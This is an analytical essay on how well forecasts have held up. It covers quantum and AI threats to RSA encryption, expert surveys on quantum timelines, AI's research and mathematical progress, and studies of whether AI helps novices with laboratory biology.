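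The continued absence of a published attack should hardly change the estimate of the danger. Ordinarily, months without one would make it less likely that an attack exists. Here, though, the finders have announced that they are withholding their methods, so an absence of publications is nearly as likely if the danger is large as if it is small. If Anthropic and OpenAI miss their 2027 deadline without giving a reason, that would be better evidence that the danger is small.

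### Routes that the forecasts left out

Official warnings used to describe only one threat to public-key encryption, quantum computers. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (NSA, 2023), three US agencies warned that attackers could collect data now and decrypt it with future quantum computers. Alspach describes the technology industry as assuming the same threat. Forecasters built this assumption into their questions, and the Global Risk Institute's survey and Sevilla and Riedel's extrapolation both covered only quantum computers.

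A forecast of that kind covers only attacks by quantum computers. The chance that RSA-2048 fails by any method is at least as high as the chance that a quantum computer breaks it, and may be much higher. Sevilla and Riedel's estimate of less than 5 percent before 2039 therefore didn't show that RSA would be safe until then, although a reader could easily take it that way.

Recht made a similar leap the day before the NSA's announcement. He argued that quantum computers don't usefully exist and that no one has used one to factor a number larger than 15, and he said the prospect of one destroying encryption didn't frighten him. Even if he is right about the hardware, his argument doesn't cover an attack that runs on ordinary computers. It is unclear from the public statements whether the withheld discoveries need a quantum computer. But the December warnings followed mathematical discoveries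 rather than a larger machine, so a forecaster who watched only qubit counts would have missed the reason for them.

Attackers don't always need new mathematics either. America 2.0 describes two cases in which real RSA keys failed because of the way devices had generated them. In 2012, researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had used too little randomness. In 2017, a flaw in security chips made by Infineon made some 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys practical to factor. Neither case broke RSA itself, but the affected keys could be broken without a quantum computer.

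People could also have foreseen that AI might become good at breaking codes. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for this ability to arrive (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Standards bodies were still considering many new schemes, so AI attacks could expose the weak ones and increase confidence in the rest. He also thought a much worse outcome was possible, in which AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

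The omission has done less harm than it might have because, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, the replacement that governments chose to guard against quantum computers also avoids the withheld weaknesses. Martin reports Whitehouse's estimate that about 70 percent of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The most exposed organisations are those that delayed the change because they doubted that quantum computers would arrive. Whitehouse said the possibility that quantum computers "may never turn up" did not excuse missing the deadlines.

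## How surveys of quantum and AI experts have held up

Security managers and government agencies often plan their move to post-quantum cryptography around a yearly survey of quantum computing experts, which the Global Risk Institute in Canada has published since 2019. The experts' probabilities have risen in each of the last three editions. That could mean they keep underestimating progress, but part of the rise comes from how the survey works.

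### Two averages from one set of answers

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani conduct the survey. Both work for evolutionQ, a company that sells help with post-quantum migration, and they declare this interest. They invite leading researchers in quantum hardware, theory and error correction, most of whom work at universities. Since 2019, their main question has been how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a number the size of RSA-2048 in under a day.

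Each expert picks one of seven ranges. Mosca and Piani then calculate a "pessimistic" average, which uses the lowest value in each range, and an "optimistic" one, which uses the highest. "Optimistic" means that the machine arrives early, which is bad news for anyone who relies on encryption. In 2024 the answers for the next ten years were:

| Answer | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Experts |
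|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (under 1%) | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 5% | 30% | 7 |
| About 50% | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely (over 70%) | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 99% | 100% | 0 |

The averages are 19 and 34 percent. They differ only because of the width of the ranges. The experts' own estimates of the probability varied far more, with four below 1 percent and two above 95 percent, so at least one of these groups badly misjudged the evidence.

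### Seven editions

The seventh edition is dated March 2026. In it, Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, give a ten-year probability of 28 to 49 percent, based on answers from 26 experts. The optimistic averages have developed as follows, with the figures for 2022 taken from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*:

| Edition | Next five years | Next ten years |
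|---|---|---|
| 2019, 2020 and 2021 | below 14% | below 34% |
| 2022 | 6% | 27% |
| 2023 | 11% | 31% |
| 2024 | 14% | 34% |
| 2025 (March 2026) | – | 49% |

According to a review by the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the experts knew of Gidney's estimate of under a million qubits for RSA-2048 and the work by Chevignard and colleagues that made it possible. They answered before Iceberg Quantum lowered the figure below 100,000 and Google and Oratomic published their designs for attacking elliptic curves. The survey also had no questions about elliptic curves, which a smaller machine could break.

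Ivezic concludes that a yearly opinion survey can't keep up with the field, and he prefers to track measured engineering capabilities with tools he built. These measures update faster, but turning them into a date takes the same kind of judgement that the survey collects. In June 2026 Gershteyn and Alber, who combined a hardware model with expert surveys, put the chance of a code-breaking machine at about one in six by 2035 and 30 percent by 2040. Mosca and Piani's experts gave 51 to 70 percent by roughly 2040.

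The panel has also shrunk, from nearly fifty members in 2021, according to Inside Quantum Technology, to 37 in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in the latest edition. If the six most sceptical members of the 2024 panel had left and nobody else had changed an answer, the optimistic average would have risen from 34 to 42 percent. That is an extreme case, but it would account for about half of the latest 15-point increase. Moving one person from "unlikely" to "about 50%" adds only 1.5 points to the average, so about ten people would have to make that move to produce the whole increase. Ivezic therefore goes too far when he suggests that two or three people switching ranges could produce a dramatic change.

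### Judging a forecast before the event

Nobody can yet check these probabilities against the outcome, but their changes over time provide a partial test. A good forecaster's revisions should average zero, so a steady upward drift suggests that the forecaster has been underestimating the probability.

The test works only for a fixed date, but the survey's ten-year window moves forward every year. An expert who has always expected the machine around 2040 would give a higher ten-year probability in each edition without changing their mind.

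The five-year and ten-year averages allow a rough correction for the moving ten-year window. In 2022 the optimistic estimate for 2032 was 27 percent. The 2023 panel gave 11 percent for 2028 and 31 percent for 2033, and linear interpolation between them gives 27 percent for 2032. The same calculation for the 2024 panel gives 26 percent. The experts had hardly changed their minds in two years, and the published figure rose from 27 to 34 percent almost entirely because each survey's window ended a year later than the last. Mosca and Piani found the same consistency when they compared their surveys by calendar year, especially among people who had taken part every time.

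The latest edition is different. The 2024 answers imply an optimistic estimate of about 40 percent for 2035, and the new panel gave 49 percent. If the surveys were a year apart, about nine of the fifteen points reflect higher estimates for the same date, and the other six come from the moving window. On the pessimistic reading, about five of the nine points are a real rise. (Ivezic gives the earlier pessimistic figure as 14 percent instead of 19, which makes it look as if the estimate doubled.)

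According to Ivezic, the earlier surveys, from 2019 to 2021, gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s. Mosca and Piani attribute the later dip to lower expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital became scarcer and some research programmes paused. Estimates for a fixed date therefore fell, stayed level for about two years and rose once, whereas a habit of underestimating progress would have produced a steady rise.

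Even a steady drift would be weak evidence, because the forecasts in every edition concern the same single event and many of the same people answer each time. Fourteen members of the 2024 panel had taken part in every survey since 2019, so the seven editions are far from independent tests. One surprising paper can also shift everyone's forecasts at once.

A run of increases can be consistent with good forecasting. Suppose an estimate has an 80 percent chance of rising by 4 points each year and a 20 percent chance of falling by 16. The average change is zero, but the estimate will rise five years in a row about a third of the time. Progress in quantum computing could follow this pattern if the news is modestly good in most years and a serious obstacle emerges in a few.

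### The Metaculus date

The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions from volunteers and combines them into a community estimate. Its question *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020) asks when such a machine will first factor any of the RSA numbers. The smallest has 100 decimal digits, about a sixth as many as RSA-2048, and an ordinary computer can factor it easily. This could therefore happen well before a quantum computer threatens encryption in use.

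In November 2025 Bashir (2025), in *From 2052 to 2034*, reported that the community's date had moved forward by almost twenty years. The article gives no date for the 2052 estimate, and dated copies of the page show a much smaller change during 2025:

| Time of reading | Median date | Forecasters | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | April 2039 | 98 | Metaculus |
| About mid-2025 | January 2040 | 102 | Metaculus |
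| 19 November 2025 | 2034 | – | Bashir |
| About June 2026 | July 2034 | 134 | Metaculus |
| About November 2026 | March 2035 | 136 | Metaculus |

The median date moved about five years earlier in 2025. That is a large revision, because a median date should normally move later as time passes without the event. However, the middle half of the forecasts in January 2025 ran from 2032 to 2054, so the new date was well within the range the community had considered plausible.

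The lack of movement in 2026 is harder to explain. The estimated requirement for breaking RSA-2048 fell almost tenfold that February, yet the median forecast then moved eight months later. The forecasters may have expected such a fall, or they may think hardware is the main obstacle. Many may not have returned to update their answers. Only two more people took part between the last two readings, so the median may mostly reflect what people thought in 2025.

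A separate question about RSA-2048 had a median of September 2035 in an undated reading on Metaculus' *When will the first 49+ qubit universal quantum computer be constructed?* (2017). That is only six months after the latest date for any RSA number, although factoring RSA-2048 is much harder. The RSA-2048 question had just 19 forecasters, so the small gap probably reflects different groups of forecasters rather than a considered judgement about how quickly quantum computers will grow.

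### Bernstein's earlier estimate

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein expected an earlier date than most of the institute's experts. In a 2023 talk at the US Federal Reserve, he gave 50 percent odds that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and the same odds that a public one would do so by 2032. The institute's panel that year gave about 27 percent for 2032, even on the optimistic reading. Bernstein (2026) recalls that he also warned against the common mistake of ignoring advances in algorithms.

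His warning has held up well, because estimates of what it takes to break RSA-2048 have fallen steeply since then, partly through better algorithms. His dates are still untested, and his estimate for a secret machine may never be testable. In mid-2026 the best hardware Gershteyn and Alber could cite had 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, so qubit counts would have to grow about a hundredfold in six years to reach Iceberg Quantum's figure by his date for a public machine.

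Bernstein warned about advances that people make. How quickly AI might add to them depends on its ability to do research, which forecasters have also had to predict. In 2024 Mosca and Piani asked their experts to rate five possible sources of unexpected progress: algorithms, hardware, error correction, modular designs and compilation (translating an algorithm into machine operations). The list did not include AI, though respondents could add other sources.

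### Forecasts of AI's research ability

Forecasts about AI are easier to check than those about quantum computers, because many of the predicted events have already happened. The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been settled by 2025.

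Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
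|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely outcome is weak evidence, since events with a 9 percent chance do happen. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the same advances in language models probably helped with all of them, so it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities. Even if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would have been at most 2.3 percent by the superforecasters' figures or 8.6 percent by the experts'.

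Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, some of them about biological weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose forecasts for 2050 to trust.

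### The Millennium Prize question

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In August and September 2025 the institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems or substantially help someone to do so. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems. The panel's forecasts, reported in *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

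AI solved one about a year later. Quanta Magazine reported that the problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Then, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

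Volunteer forecasters were further off. In November 2025 the Metaculus community expected the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. The Riemann forecast, which came from only 21 people, was 33 years too late.

The expert panel's forecasts are close to what one would get by ignoring AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. At that pace, the chance of another solution was about 9 percent by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. The panel gave 10 and 20 percent for a solution with AI's help. The match may be a coincidence, and the experts may have reasoned quite differently, but their near-term forecasts imply almost no speedup from AI on these problems.

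More recent forecasts have done somewhat better, though progress has still tended to come earlier than predicted. The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for a model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

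That survey also repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040. The repeated question measures drift more cleanly than the quantum survey does, because the date was fixed and the comparison included only people who answered both times. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Most people changed their answers little, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point. A single revision can't establish a habit of underestimating AI, but the upward shift is consistent with the errors on the settled questions.

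There are exceptions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. One-year forecasts on familiar tests had less room for error than the tournament's three-year forecasts.

### Why the forecasts missed

The people who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were too hopeful about clean technology, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain their errors. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group had predicted.

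Narrow expertise probably contributed to the errors. The 277 experts who answered the Millennium Prize question were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Mathematicians were not among the groups the institute recruited. Most of the quantum panel specialize in building or programming quantum computers and have no particular reason to follow AI research. Knowing the field helped the AI specialists in the tournament, who gave the actual outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were still far off.

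Vague wording makes forecasts hard to interpret and score. *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (Mattsson, Bashiri and Bernstein, 2025) reproduces an online exchange in which an author had to explain which way a German government study's "conservative" estimate leaned. The estimate meant that a code-breaking machine would very probably exist within 16 years. The Millennium Prize question has a similar problem. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* called its phrase about substantial help highly subjective, and the institute leaves the decision to a panel of five mathematicians. According to Scientific American, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as written, but perhaps not as many experts had imagined it. Vagueness can't explain why the errors about AI ran in one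 direction, though, since the largest miss was on the Olympiad question, which was fairly clear.

There is more evidence that forecasters assumed methods would stay fixed or improve only at their old pace. Sevilla and Riedel held the requirement for breaking RSA constant. Mosca and Piani's 2024 report used the 2019 design with 20 million qubits to illustrate what the task would take. Their experts raised their estimates after Gidney's paper appeared, which suggests that many had not expected the requirement to fall so far. New experiments in error correction also impressed them and contributed to the change.

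The experts could have anticipated most of the drop in the qubit requirement, which had halved about every 14 months from 2012 to 2019. Extending that trend from 20 million qubits would have given about 570,000 by May 2025, somewhat below Gidney's estimate of 900,000. Two estimates are weak evidence of a trend, but the simple rule that did so well in the tournament would have done well here too.

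The difference between AI and clean technology may also matter for quantum computers. Carbon capture and hydrogen depend on building industrial plants, whereas better software or a better algorithm can spread almost at once. A code-breaking quantum computer needs both new methods and new hardware. The sample is small, but it suggests that experts are more likely to underestimate how fast the hardware requirement falls than how fast the hardware supply grows.

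## What experts predicted about AI and laboratory biology, and what happened

Most forecasters in one group expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but it did so in April 2025. Another group expected AI to roughly double beginners' success in the laboratory, but a trial that summer found no clear improvement.

### The 2025 forecast of epidemic risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent.

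The experts then considered 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, their median estimate rose to 1.5 percent a year, or one epidemic about every 67 years. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the superforecasters' results were similar but gives no separate figures for them.

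The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent. With two safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent, eliminating about nine tenths of the increase. The safeguards were that AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, and that the law would require companies that make custom DNA to check their customers and orders.

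That estimate assumes the safeguards work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from 2025 models despite the safeguards.

Some of the fivefold rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent may reflect AI advances beyond the test score itself. The experts had to imagine that AI reached the score by early 2026, and if it did, it was probably advancing quickly in other ways too.

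Nobody will be able to check these risk estimates directly for a long time, because a year without such an epidemic is very likely under both. The chance is 99.7 percent under the lower estimate and 98.5 percent under the higher one. Even twenty years without an epidemic would lower the odds in favour of the higher estimate by only about a fifth. The predictions about AI's abilities are much easier to check.

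### Matching the virologists

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its questions are about solving problems that come up in complex virology experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists on questions in their own fields.

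The forecast asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than the average expert's performance. Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to measure such teams' performance and found that o3 had already reached that level. Only months earlier, the median survey respondent had expected this to happen after 2030, so it came at least five years early.

Part of this error may have arisen because some forecasters did not know what existing AI models could do. Models had outperformed individual experts for many months before the test's developers could confirm it.

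The scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a participant has to identify all the correct ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74 percent of the time will get the whole question right about 22 percent of the time, like the average expert. Judging 85 percent of the statements correctly gives a score of about 44 percent, like o3's, so a score can double with a smaller improvement in judgement.

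The test measures whether someone can diagnose a problem that an expert has already described clearly. It doesn't measure whether a beginner would notice the problem, describe it well enough to get useful advice, or carry out that advice. It also leaves out obtaining materials and equipment. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what such tests measure and the actual danger.

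AI has improved further since then. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the test in November 2026, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer, and SecureBio tested a version without some of its usual safeguards.

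The latest gains were uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor on the virology test but lower on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test tasks no longer provide useful information about models, and that recent progress is concentrated in the difficult tasks.

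High scores are also harder to interpret than low ones. One of the laboratory trial's designers points out in an essay (METR, 2026) that companies could use these tests to help rule out danger as long as AI did worse than experts. Now that AI does better, someone has to find out whether its knowledge helps people in a laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this question from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the filters that screen for dangerous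 requests switched off.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

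Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main measure would be success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
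| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the main result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

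The trial was too small because its designers had expected many more people to succeed, assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steps follow one another and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

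Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the planned ones, so it is more tentative. For these people and these models, it suggests that there is a small benefit and that a large one is unlikely.

The participants differed more than the averages show. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2 or 3 percent of people would have managed both. At least 5 percent in each group did, so the same few people tended to succeed at both. Those few matter more to a forecast of misuse than the average beginner does, and five of them succeeded without AI.

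### Who predicted the result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasters' median predictions for success at all three core tasks. The last column is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

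| Who predicted | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. Their forecast of 8 percent for the internet group was nearly right, but their 16 percent for the AI group was three times the actual rate. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, possibly because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

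The virologists best predicted the effect of AI. They expected it to multiply success by only about 1.3, which is closer to the trial's result than the superforecasters' factor of two and roughly matches the later combined analysis. Their larger error was in predicting how well the beginners would do.

Both rankings are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the superforecasters had the lowest predictions and the virologists the highest in more than three quarters of the samples. Across 12 questions about the trial, the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts.

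Chance alone can't explain the error for the AI group. If 27 percent of beginners with AI could do the core tasks, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16 percent, it would be about one in 300. The overall forecast of 12 percent for the internet group is easier to defend, because at that rate five or fewer successes would occur about 9 percent of the time.

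The result only slightly changed the forecasters' estimates of the wider danger. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them learned the outcome and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

### Whether the errors were opposite

Forecasters expected AI's knowledge to improve more slowly than it did, and they overestimated how many beginners would succeed with its help. The evidence for the first error is strong on this one test, because the gap between forecast and outcome was at least five years. The second error is harder to interpret, because the forecast for the AI group combined a judgement about beginners with one about AI.

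The overall forecast was about 5.2 times too high for the AI group and 1.8 times too high for the internet group, which had no AI. The error for the AI group therefore combines a 1.8-fold overestimate of the beginners with a roughly 2.8-fold overestimate of AI's help. On a logarithmic scale, these account for roughly one third and two thirds of the error, respectively.

Even those two thirds are uncertain, because the forecasters expected AI to multiply success by about 2.3, which lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial clearly shows that they expected too many people with AI to succeed, but only suggests that they exaggerated the difference AI makes.

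The two predictions also came from different surveys, so the same people may not have made both mistakes. Respondents estimated a date in one survey and a success rate in the other.

Still, the assumption that knowledge translates easily into laboratory success could produce both the overestimate of AI's practical help and too much concern about test scores. Someone who assumes this will treat a high score as a sign that beginners can now do the work. The experts in the 2025 study seem to have reasoned partly this way when they estimated that the risk would be five times higher if AI matched virologists on a written test.

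AI had already matched the top team by the time Parry and colleagues first surveyed forecasters. If those forecasters had followed the 2025 experts' conditional estimate, they might have put the risk for 2028 near 1.5 percent. Their median was 0.3 percent, although their question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. Either many of them didn't know about the test result or they thought it mattered less than the earlier experts had expected.

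The comparison is inexact because the panels had different members. Still, it is a reason for caution about conditional forecasts, which people make before they know how the condition will come about. An expert who says "if AI reaches this score, the risk is 1.5 percent" may be imagining a far more capable system than the one that first reaches it.

AI's measured benefit is much larger on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 beginners worked on difficult biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The estimate of 4.16 is quite uncertain, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87, but the bottom of that range is about as high as the top of Active Site's.

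The AI models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them. The beginners therefore missed some of the models' benefit even before any practical work, because they asked poor questions or failed to recognise the best answer. In the laboratory they also had to carry out the advice correctly, which gave them more chances to fail.

### Bad advice and missing skill

Hong and colleagues suggest that text may be a poor way to teach practical skills. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model spot a problem. Participants who used AI more didn't do noticeably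 better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to compare.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with planning that people can do entirely on a computer.

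In the original analysis, 56 people with AI appeared to have planned correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41 percent, compared with the 21 percent that the original count implied.

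Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. If better models had led all of them to use a workable plan, and they had then succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have been a success rate of 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who found a good plan were likely to be more capable in the laboratory as well.

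Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters for beginners. But better planning wouldn't have removed the other obstacles, since more than 80% of the AI group also failed to produce the virus.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this. Growing cells depends on careful technique that people usually learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Success rates on the other core tasks were much lower, so this result doesn't hold for every skill.

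SecureBio helped develop the virology test, and its researchers took part in both the rereading of the trial and the argument about basic skills. The case that practical barriers are weaker than the trial suggested therefore relies heavily on one organisation's work, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

### How far the trial still applies

The trial tested people using models available in the summer of 2025. According to METR, companies released four new leading models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and warned against using them as an estimate of the worst case. By December 2026, the tested models were well over a year old.

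Its setting was also easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and chose a virus that is easier to make than influenza. A person working alone would have to overcome the obstacles that these choices removed. But participants had only 156 hours, couldn't study the tasks at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. Someone serious about making a virus could take longer and might already have relevant skills.

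Newer evidence is still inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relied on the Active Site trial when it described the laboratory evidence as mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported better results for novices who consult AI. A randomised pilot at Los Alamos had only ten participants. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with models from 2026.

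Several newer tests try to get closer to laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the marking criteria. The agents understood earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to short hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

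That result comes from a company that works on this problem, and each agent tried each task only once. The agents were also marked against the laboratory's decisions at the time, which may not always have been the only sensible choices. But the result suggests that the models still have trouble deciding which part of their knowledge matters, and a beginner can't easily decide that for them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another test, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that earlier tests relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which are clearer than the failed experiments and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. Neither new test measures how much AI helps a person.

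The evidence has a larger gap on how AI affects people who already have biological training. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they had AI's help and 0.37 when they had only the internet, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. METR expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

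More trials with beginners would be affordable. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one of the leading written biology tests. METR thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger problem than money. It proposes a new trial about every six months.

After learning the 2025 result, forecasters predicted that a repeat study would find 7 percent of beginners with AI completing the core tasks in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Those figures look low now that newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held people back. The forecasters also made their predictions before the reanalysis appeared, and they may have given too much weight to a single surprising result.

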